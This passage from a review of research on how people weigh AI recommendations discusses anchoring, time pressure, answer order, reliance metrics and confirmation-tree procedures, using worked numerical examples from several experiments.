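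(The paper's next equation, which adds time to this one, omits the first "1 −" in the second term. This must be a misprint, because the appendix has the correct form.)

To see how the probe results affect overall accuracy, suppose the AI is right on 70 per cent of cases and people accept 90 per cent of its correct answers. Suppose they also reject 48 per cent of its wrong answers at 10 seconds and 67 per cent at 25. Their accuracy would be 77 per cent at 10 seconds and 83 per cent at 25. But extra time may also lead people to reject more of the AI's correct answers. If they accepted only 80 per cent of these at 25 seconds, their accuracy would be 76 per cent, slightly lower than at 10 seconds. The more accurate the AI, the less people gain from rejecting its errors. With an AI that is right on 90 per cent of cases, the same increase in rejected errors would add only about 2 points to accuracy.

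It therefore makes sense to spend more time on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Nobody knows in advance which cases those are, so the rule uses the AI's confidence as a guide. It gives high-confidence cases the shortest allowed time and low-confidence cases the longest possible time. For example, if half the cases are low-confidence, the average time is 17.5 seconds and the minimum is 10, high-confidence cases get 10 seconds and low-confidence cases get 25.

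Rastogi and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from this assumption. The assumption could fail if the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, or if people can catch the AI's confident errors when they have time to look. For this reason, the paper recommends keeping some time for high-confidence cases. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest instead that the algorithm withhold its recommendation on some of the uncertain cases.

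The second experiment tested the rule with about 480 online workers and 40 student records. The AI was right on 60 per cent of the records. The workers could see three useful facts that the AI lacked, so they had a chance of correcting it. The experimenters randomly assigned each worker to one of five groups.

| Group | Seconds per record | Accuracy, all records | Accuracy, low-confidence records where the AI was wrong |
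|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time by confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time by confidence, with explanation | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group. Seeing the AI's answers helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

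The last column is the paper's best evidence that the AI's answer shifts people's decisions towards it. The experimenters randomly assigned people to the no-AI group and the group with time by confidence, and both groups had 25 seconds for these records. People were right 61.8 per cent of the time without the AI, but only 37.5 per cent of the time when they saw its wrong answer, so a wrong recommendation changed about a quarter of the decisions. This still doesn't show that β was above 1, since people had again heard that the AI was 85 per cent accurate.

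The effect of time did not reappear. On the low-confidence records where the AI was wrong, people with 25 seconds did only 1.1 points better than people with 17.5, but based on the slope from the first experiment, the gap should have been about 7.5 points. On the high-confidence records, the group with 10 seconds agreed with the AI less often (84 per cent) than the group with 17.5 (88 per cent), the reverse of what the first experiment would suggest. Rastogi and colleagues think the 10-second group may have come to distrust the AI because they always saw its least reliable predictions in their long slots.

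The last group did statistically significantly better on the AI's low-confidence errors than the other three groups with an AI. They had the same time limits as the group above them, but they could also see whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". A warning of low confidence is a good reason to give an answer less weight, so their improvement may have nothing to do with time. Testing this would have required a group that saw the labels but had the same time for every record.

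### Time pressure in other experiments

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studied time pressure with logic puzzles. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used on-screen rules to choose one of several medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

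In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a countdown. In the recommendation-first workflow, overreliance was 51 per cent without the countdown and 56 per cent with it, not a significant difference. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without a countdown, and overreliance was clearly higher with it, at 59 per cent compared with 41 per cent. Swaroop and colleagues attribute the weaker result in the first experiment to a carry-over effect, in which people kept up the faster pace after the countdown was gone.

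Another possible explanation is that the countdown made people worse at the puzzles, so it was sensible for them to rely more on the AI, which scored 0.70. In the second experiment, people working without an AI scored 0.66 without the countdown and 0.51 with it. In the first, they scored about the same either way (0.58 and 0.59). Overreliance rose clearly only in the second experiment. The unaided groups were small, and the experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, but it fits the model with β fixed at 1.

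Time can have the opposite effect in a judgement-first workflow. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, in which people answered alone and then had a limited time to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. Less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decisions in emergency medicine, describes the same result, saying that people with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Insufficient adjustment would predict this if people's own first answer is the anchor, though people in a hurry may also just leave an answer as it is. Limiting the time people had to study the case beforehand had no consistent effect.

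Time pressure has thus increased reliance in two recommendation-first experiments but not in two others from the same two research groups. Röseler and colleagues found no effect on numerical anchoring, and the apparent effect among pathologists could partly come from noisier first estimates. A deadline probably makes people follow an AI more when it leaves them too little time to work out the answer themselves. None of these experiments shows that a deadline also raises the AI weight.

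### Whether the AI's answer comes before or after the person's

If an AI's answer acts as an anchor, people should agree with it less when they have to commit to their own answer first. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen compared this workflow with one that shows the AI's answer from the start. In their large online experiment, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial if released, and another 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. The experimenters divided each group among six conditions, including both workflows and a condition without the AI. The outcomes were yes-or-no, but people answered with percentages in steps of ten.

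Green and Chen scored accuracy on a scale where 0 was the accuracy of unaided people and 1 was the accuracy of the AI alone. For defendants, the score was 0.46 in the recommendation-first workflow and 0.60 in the judgement-first workflow. For loans, the scores were 0.68 and 0.82. The judgement-first workflow also reduced a racial disparity. Relative to the AI's estimates, people's estimates were 2.3 points higher for black defendants than for white ones in the recommendation-first workflow, and 0.6 points higher in the judgement-first workflow.

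In the judgement-first workflow, about 70 per cent of the improvement over people who never saw the AI for defendants, and 75 per cent for loans, was already present in people's initial estimates. They made these estimates before seeing the AI's figure for that case, so less anchoring on the case in hand is not the main reason for the better accuracy. Green and Chen think the AI's figures on earlier cases had trained people to make better estimates. Accuracy was also higher in the conditions where people matched the AI's figure more often, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people did well by resisting it.

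In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight gave provisional answers before seeing them. The AI displayed a confidence figure for each finding and flagged those at 60 per cent or more with a red triangle.

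The radiologists agreed with the AI on 91 per cent of findings in the recommendation-first workflow and 89 per cent in the judgement-first workflow. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about those. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists marked it present 71 per cent of the time in the recommendation-first workflow and 65 per cent in the other.

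The most informative comparison is between findings just above and just below the 60 per cent line. The chance that a radiologist marked a finding as present jumped at the line by 24 percentage points in the recommendation-first workflow and by 11 points in the judgement-first workflow. The triangle should have made little difference, because a finding with a confidence of 61 per cent is hardly more likely to be present than one with 59 per cent, and the radiologists could see these figures.

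The smaller jump can't be due mainly to the triangles, because the judgement-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing them. It probably reflects chance differences between the findings just above and just below the line. The triangles' effect is therefore closer to 13 points, the difference between the two jumps. This effect is better evidence of anchoring bias than a general rise in agreement, because the triangle carries so little extra information. However, the estimate comes from 19 people, and the size of the jumps depends on the lines the researchers fitted to the data.

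Anchoring did not make the radiologists noticeably less accurate. They were right 91 per cent of the time in the recommendation-first workflow and 90 per cent in the other, against 94 per cent for the AI alone. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's answers first did slightly better when the AI was right (96 per cent against 94) and worse when it was wrong (62 per cent against 66). In an unplanned later analysis, the extra agreement with the AI came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings that the AI flagged, the agreement rate was 67 per cent in the recommendation-first workflow and 65 per cent in the other.

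### Newer tests of the order

Other experiments have given mixed results on whether the order matters. Fogliato and colleagues mention two earlier ones. In one, people followed wrong advice less in the judgement-first workflow, while the other, by some of the same researchers, found no difference. In the second alien experiment, overreliance without a countdown was 41 per cent in the recommendation-first workflow and 36 per cent in the judgement-first workflow, but the difference was not significant. With a countdown, the rates were 59 and 44 per cent, a significant difference. Answering first may therefore protect people mainly when they would otherwise be too rushed to work out an answer.

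People in another study revised their answers much more often than the radiologists, who did so in only about 5 per cent of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence and then saw an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time, and people with the highest confidence 35.9 per cent of the time. This analysis covers only 206 trials from 27 people, but even its lowest rate is about seven times the radiologists' rate.

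Several differences could explain the gap. The radiologists were experts, and they would have had to make the effort to reopen a list of 33 answers for each X-ray, while the puzzle solvers had one answer to reconsider. Sensible use of advice would also produce the link with confidence, because people who are unsure have weaker evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which online shoppers see information affects its influence, in a preregistered experiment with 278 people. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product after each step. The AI summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants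 said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring on whichever source comes first, but some of the effect could be sensible. A summary adds little for someone who has just read reviews that make the same points, whereas reviews can add detail after a summary. The experiment supports the general idea that an AI's output has more influence when people see it early. It is weaker evidence of how often people would accept a wrong yes-or-no answer, because the participants gave ratings on a five-point scale and the summaries did not recommend a decision.

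### Effort, bonuses and attitudes towards AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. The experiment varied other conditions, but everyone saw the figure and the table together, so it can't show whether answering before seeing the AI's figure would have helped.

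Workers checked ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure from the AI. Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's figure, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. This directly shows that people agree with an AI more when disagreeing has a downside for them, as in the theory of McLaughlin and Spiess. The downside here was a few seconds of effort instead of blame for a mistake, and it could have had this effect without changing what anyone believed about the figure.

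The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half, but both groups performed about equally well on the remaining seven. The workers seem to have had to spot the early errors themselves, so those who missed them had no reason to trust the AI less. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may have already had firm views about AI or judged each table afresh.

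A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers had no clear effect either. It was small (£0.75), and most people could expect not to win it. By contrast, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could also decline to answer. When they had AI advice, money at stake made them more likely to override it, and they gave more correct answers. Incentives may help when people can find the right answer but aren't trying hard enough, and may do little when the task is too difficult.

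Workers in the emissions task caught fewer of the harder errors. They caught 82 per cent of the errors in which the AI's figure had wrong digits, and about 77 per cent of those in which it came from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A person who doesn't know the rule has little reason to reject the figure, so accepting it is weak evidence of anchoring. Probe trials therefore have to use errors that people can recognise.

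The time workers chose to spend is weak evidence about the effects of time pressure. By itself, it was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and the experimental conditions, those who spent longer accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Because workers set their own pace, the more careful ones may simply have been slower.

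Attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictor of performance. Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. In the Bayesian model, the favourable group may have had a higher AI weight, or a weight of 1 and overestimated the AI's accuracy. The survey measured general attitudes, not how accurate people expected the AI to be on this task, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

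## When following the AI is a bias and when it is good judgement

People can follow a wrong answer for good reasons. Collins argues that workers in the student-record experiments were right to rely on the AI, because the experimenters had told them it was 85 per cent accurate. The AI was less accurate than they said, and following it led the workers into errors, but using information isn't a bias just because the information turns out to be misleading.

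Collins also notices that in the second experiment, the groups that accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers also accepted fewer of its right ones. People who accept fewer wrong answers may therefore just be following the AI less in general.

Collins also claims that people usually move too little towards good advice. Some of the evidence comes from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people could use an algorithm's forecasts and, in some groups, change them. Collins compared the final forecasts of people who chose to use the algorithm with the algorithm's original forecasts. The changes made no overall difference to accuracy in a group that could adjust forecasts by up to 10 points, but they made the errors larger in a group that could change 10 of the forecasts.

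The first claim is hard to dispute, but it shows only that we can't tell whether participants gave the AI the right weight just from the fact that they accepted wrong answers.

### Pull from worthless advice

People still move somewhat towards advice they know is worthless, which is the best reply to Collins. Schultze's participants moved towards numbers that they knew were randomly generated. This is a bias even by Collins's standard, because Collins accepts that people have adjusted too little if an irrelevant anchor affects their answer at all. The veterinary X-ray experiment provides a close parallel with a real AI, whose red triangles made radiologists more likely to report a finding while giving them almost no new information.

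So part of the pull is not a response to information. People can still rely too little on useful advice, however. Suppose they give a weight of 0.15 to advice that deserves 0, and 0.4 to advice that deserves 0.6. They overuse the first and underuse the second, which would happen if their response to advice varied too little with its quality.

### Too much and too little movement in one experiment

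An experiment with a real AI found something like this mixture. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid studied how people respond to an AI when they don't know how it produces its answers (the "DGP", or data-generating process). In the experiment, 377 people in the United States each saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. The AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. A bonus gave them a reason to report what they believed.

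Participants left their figure unchanged 78.6 per cent of the time. If a figure above 50 per cent counts as an answer of "over 21", they were right 61.8 per cent of the time before the advice and 66.2 per cent after it. The AI was right 76.3 per cent of the time, and it did better alone than 91 per cent of the participants did with its help.

Kovach and colleagues fitted a biased Bayesian model to these figures and found an AI weight (β) of 0.51, about half the benchmark of 1. The AI classified 82.5 per cent of the people over 21 as "over 21", and 30 per cent of those under 21, so this answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75. With a weight of 0.51, it multiplies them by only about 1.7. This underweighting is the opposite of anchoring bias. However, if the same faces misled both the AI and the participants, the right weight was below 1.

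A single weight also does not show how much the response varied. The last column below gives the change that β = 1 would produce. It is calculated from the average first figure or, if the paper does not give one, from the middle of the range.

| First figure for "over 21" | AI's answer | Average change towards the AI | Change with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | 29 points | 4 points |
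| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | 8 points | 24 points |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | 8 points | 32 points |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | 20 points | 7 points |

Unsure participants moved much less than the benchmark, and nearly certain ones moved much more. The large movements may still have been sensible, because participants' first answers were right only 62 per cent of the time. Someone who gave a figure of 2 per cent was therefore probably overconfident and had good reason to reconsider when the AI disagreed. The small movements are harder to defend, although correlated errors would justify some of the caution.

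Two other models predicted the average pattern better than the Bayesian one. In the simpler one, people treat the AI's answer as a limit on what they can reasonably believe. "More likely over 21" rules out any estimate below 50 per cent, so people already above 50 don't move, and people below it move part of the way to 50. With the fitted weight, someone at 10 per cent would move to about 32. This would explain why people often kept their estimate when the AI agreed with them.

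Kovach and colleagues also told about half of the participants that the AI was right roughly 76 per cent of the time. This hardly affected how they used its answers or how accurate they believed it was. At the end, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68 per cent on average and the other group put it at 67. The experiment therefore can't show what people would do if they came to believe that an AI was more accurate. It also exposes a gap in Collins's argument, because people who hear that an AI is 85 per cent accurate may believe its accuracy is lower, so experimenters need to ask them what they believe.

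The AI was an age-estimation model from 2018. With a more accurate AI of the kind available in 2026, people who were just as reluctant to move their estimates toward the AI's would miss out on a larger gain in accuracy.

### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

A person can follow an AI about as often as they should but do so in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the problem of how often people follow the AI from the problem of when they follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which the person chooses the AI's answer, out of those where their own answer was different. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. People over-rely on the AI if their reliance level is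 higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-rely if it is lower.

The framework measures the cost of each problem in lost accuracy (or in whatever else the task rewards):

reliance loss = (ideal score − best possible score at the person's reliance level) ÷ possible gain

discrimination loss = (best possible score at the person's reliance level − person's score) ÷ possible gain

The possible gain is the ideal score minus the score from always using the person's answers or always using the AI's, whichever is higher.

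Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. In 40 of them, the facts of the case give the AI an 80 per cent chance of being right. In the other 60, its chance is 30 per cent. Always following the AI would give 50 right answers, and so would never following it. The ideal decision-maker follows it only in the first 40 cases and gets 74 right, so the possible gain over either fixed strategy is 24.

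| Decision-maker | Times the AI is followed | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 40 (all in the first group) | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows too often | 60 (30 in each group) | 56 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Follows at the right rate, but at random | 40 (16 and 24) | 50 | 0 | 1 |

The last person has exactly the right reliance level and gains nothing from having the AI.

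Even the ideal decision-maker accepts eight wrong answers, because the AI is wrong in a fifth of the first 40 cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten of them would count these eight acceptances as over-reliance, because they define over-reliance as accepting any wrong answer. Collins objects to this reasoning because it judges people by how the case turned out rather than by what they could have known. The review also found that 20 of the studies used people without relevant expertise and seven used simulated AIs.

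Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the performance they lost was due to accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering people's answers as well, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can improve on each other.

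The third was a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton. Online workers predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, either seeing the AI's recommendation first or making their own judgement first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, reliance loss was lower when people made their own judgement first, but discrimination loss was slightly higher. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right overall rate of following the AI, but not to have helped them tell when it was right.

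There are two reasons for caution about this result. The framework requires each person's answer without the AI, which a recommendation-first workflow doesn't record. The main analysis also treats every case as unique, so its ideal decision-maker in effect knows which answer turned out to be right. In the invented example, such a decision-maker would get all 100 cases right instead of 74. For the person who follows too often, discrimination loss would rise from 0.42 to 0.68 and reliance loss would fall from 0.33 to 0.20. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, which avoids the second problem.

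### How advice affects accuracy

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, gives a formula for how accurate a person will be with an AI's advice. It assumes that the person and the AI make independent errors and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it:

team accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − F) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × H

Here p_H is the person's accuracy without advice and p_AI is the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, H is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and accepts right advice.

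Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and, when the AI disagrees, accepts 60 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice. With an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, both are right in 59.5 per cent of cases, the person correctly rejects wrong advice in 6.3 per cent, and the person gives up a wrong answer for right advice in 15.3 per cent. The team is therefore right about 81 per cent of the time, more often than the person but less often than the AI. With an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, the same three figures are 42.0, 16.8 and 10.8 per cent, and the total is about 70 per cent, no better than the person alone. For this person, the team is more accurate than both the person and the AI only if the AI is right between about 61 and 78 per cent of the time.

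The formula also shows which mistakes matter most. With the more accurate AI, accepting wrong advice lowers the team's accuracy by 4 points and rejecting right advice lowers it by 10. An experimenter who looked only at the wrong advice would find that the person accepted 40 per cent of it and might diagnose anchoring bias, even though the person would be more accurate if they followed the AI every time.

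Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method for describing how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, to turn the two acceptance rates into two other measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. The measure d′ is the person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and c is their general reluctance to take advice. These correspond roughly to the two problems that Guo and colleagues separate. The person in the example has a d′ of 0.51 and a c of 0, so they have no general leaning towards taking or rejecting advice.

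If this person could change c but not d′, they would do best with the 85 per cent AI by accepting about 98 per cent of right advice and 93 per cent of wrong advice. The team would then be right 85.1 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the AI alone, because someone who can barely tell good advice from bad gains almost nothing by being selective.

### Results across many experiments

Experiments generally find that people do better with an AI than without one, but not as well as the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23, and by 0.27 in decision tasks.

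The result depended heavily on whether the AI or the people were better alone. Teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI when the AI was better, and 0.46 better than the people when the people were better. The first figure supports Collins, because in a decision with two possible answers, a team can do worse than the AI only by rejecting its correct answers. Accepting a wrong answer just makes the team as wrong as the AI.

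Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. For pictures of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent.

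The formula from Berger and colleagues gives a way to check this suggestion. If people accept 60 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice, it predicts a team accuracy of 69 per cent for the reviews, which matches the observed figure. For the birds it predicts 81 per cent, but the observed figure was 90. Accepting about 80 per cent of right advice and only 10 per cent of wrong advice would give 90. Other pairs of rates would fit too, and the errors may not have been independent, but people seem to have been much better at telling when the AI was wrong about birds than about reviews.

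Most of these experiments used AIs far weaker than those of 2026, and few involved generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Its October 2026 version includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (by 0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The shortfall is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the studies differ and the confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain.

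Neither analysis shows that the shortfall is inevitable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 2024 collection and found that most of its studies gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

### Combining independent judgements instead

If people are poor at deciding when to take advice, an organisation could avoid asking them to. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's answer before judging, so neither can anchor on it.

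The researchers simulated this procedure with over 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They paired up people who had judged the same case without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers also compared the tree with 16 conditions in which the AI gave explanations as well as advice. The tree was clearly better in 11 and worse in three. All three were from the hotel review task, where people working alone were hardly better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

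People with advice did worse mainly because they ignored it. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. The tree still did better because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

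On these averages, people given advice followed the AI in about 29 per cent of disagreements, although it was right in about 62 per cent. The tiebreakers were also right in about 62 per cent, so always accepting the AI's answer would have done as well on average as bringing in a second person, though not in the datasets where people were more accurate than the AI.

This is strong evidence of underuse, but mostly in judgement-first workflows, where a person's own first answer can act as an anchor. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate acceptance rates by comparing groups. They counted some awkward cases as zero acceptance, which may have made the estimates too low.

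The AIs were also weak by the standards of 2026. They included simple statistical models, small image classifiers and ChatGPT 3.5, which scored 52 per cent at judging news headlines when "unsure" counted as wrong. Whether the tree is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is. The table uses the paper's formulas, assuming that people are right 70 per cent of the time and that the acceptance rates are the same as before (0.6 and 0.4).

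| AI alone | Person with advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With the strongest AI, both ways of involving people reduce accuracy. There may be other reasons to keep people involved, such as accountability, but they would have to outweigh that loss.

### When anchoring removes the benefit of a human choice

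The tree works because people's judgements are independent of the AI's. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) proves a related result about rankings. In its model, an algorithm ranks several options and shows the top few to a person, who picks one. Both the algorithm and the person rank the options imperfectly, and they are less likely to produce a ranking the more pairs of options it puts in the wrong order.

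Suppose there are three possible diagnoses and an algorithm shows a doctor its top two. The doctor and the algorithm rank the diagnoses with equal accuracy, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely. Either alone would put the right diagnosis first 66.5 per cent of the time. If their rankings are independent, the doctor, choosing between those two, picks the right diagnosis 69.3 per cent of the time. Donahue and colleagues prove that this kind of gain always occurs when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and the algorithm shows two options.

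In the fully anchored version, the doctor treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, and the doctor's own ranking varies at random around it. In the example, the doctor then picks the right diagnosis only 55.2 per cent of the time. The paper proves that full anchoring makes the pair less accurate than the algorithm alone, however accurate either is.

A doctor who simply took the algorithm's first choice would be right 66.5 per cent of the time. The harm in the theorem comes from departing from the algorithm's list without independent knowledge to justify it, not from following the AI too closely. The theorem also assumes full anchoring, which is extreme. In simulations with five options, human-AI pairs with weaker anchoring could still beat the algorithm if it showed only a few options.

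### Following because disagreement is costly

People may also follow an AI they don't fully believe if a mistake is worse for them when they have gone against its recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess suppose. This extra penalty changes how sure they need to be before they disagree.

Suppose a judge regards wrongly detaining a defendant and wrongly releasing one as equally bad, and so detains anyone whose risk of offending is above 50 per cent. If a wrong release is twice as bad for the judge when the algorithm has recommended detention, the threshold in those cases falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33 per cent. A judge who puts the risk at 40 per cent after taking the recommendation into account will therefore detain the defendant, but would have released them without the extra penalty.

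McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never makes people follow recommendations less and never improves their decisions. In some situations, any recommendation is worse than none, because the harm from the penalty outweighs the benefit of the information. The effect tends to be largest when the evidence is weak and mistakes are likely whatever the person decides.

This behaviour doesn't clearly support either Collins or the researchers who see anchoring bias. The judge has weighed the evidence correctly and is responding sensibly to a real penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm, but the decisions are still worse for defendants and the public. Better information about the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't help, because the judge's beliefs are already right. The court could reduce the penalty for reasonable disagreement, or the algorithm's designers could have it recommend detention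 less often.

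## Inferring what a person would have decided without the AI

A recommendation-first workflow doesn't record what a person would have answered alone, so agreement with the AI may mean influence or coincidence. Suppose two people each give the AI's answer in 85 per cent of the cases where it is right. The first ignores the AI and would have answered 85 per cent of those cases correctly alone. The second would have answered 70 per cent correctly alone, and adopts the AI's answer in half of the cases they would have got wrong.

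Asking people for their own answer first would show what they would have decided without the AI, but it changes the workflow, and extra questions can have effects of their own. In an online experiment with 192 people, Humr and Canan (2024, *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*) found that those who had to give an intermediate judgement on an AI's advice trusted it more than those who didn't. The alternative is to leave the workflow unchanged and infer the answer people would have given.

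### Estimating the hidden answer

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI‑Assisted Decision‑making*, developed a model that uses cases people judge without the AI to infer what a person would have decided without it. In their recommendation-first experiment, people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and oven. They saw the AI's suggestions for only some of the photographs.

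The model first uses the photographs without AI to estimate each person's skill and each photograph's difficulty:

log odds of a right answer = discrimination × skill − difficulty

Discrimination is how sharply a photograph separates skilled people from unskilled ones. For example, on a photograph with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.15, someone with a skill of 1 has log odds of 0.85 of being right, which is a 70 per cent chance. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, but typically 15 people saw a given photograph without the AI and 45 saw it with the AI. The model can therefore estimate how a person would have done alone on a photograph from how others did on it and how that person did on other photographs. It also estimates the person's hidden confidence (low, medium or high).

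The model then applies a simple rule. If the person's hidden answer matches the AI's, they keep it. If it doesn't, they switch to the AI's answer with probability τ, the switching probability. Let p be the person's chance of being right alone and L the number of possible answers. The model assumes that people who are wrong are equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers, so their chance of making the same mistake as the AI by coincidence is q = (1 − p) ÷ (L − 1). The probability that they give the AI's answer is then:

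p + (1 − p) × τ, if the AI is right

q + (1 − q) × τ, if the AI is wrong

With 16 labels, an unaided accuracy of 0.70 and τ = 0.5, the first expression is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the person gives the AI's answer 85 per cent of the time when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, q is 0.30 ÷ 15 = 0.02 and the second expression is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the person gives the AI's answer 51 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent of the time and another wrong answer 14 per cent of the time.

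Researchers infer τ from the observed agreement rates. How well this works depends on the number of labels. The table shows the τ they would infer if the true values were p = 0.70 and τ = 0.5 but their estimate of p were slightly wrong.

| Cases used | Agreement with the AI | τ if they think p is 0.65 | τ if they think p is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 85% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| AI wrong, 16 labels | 51% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
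| AI wrong, 2 labels | 65% | 0.46 | 0.53 |

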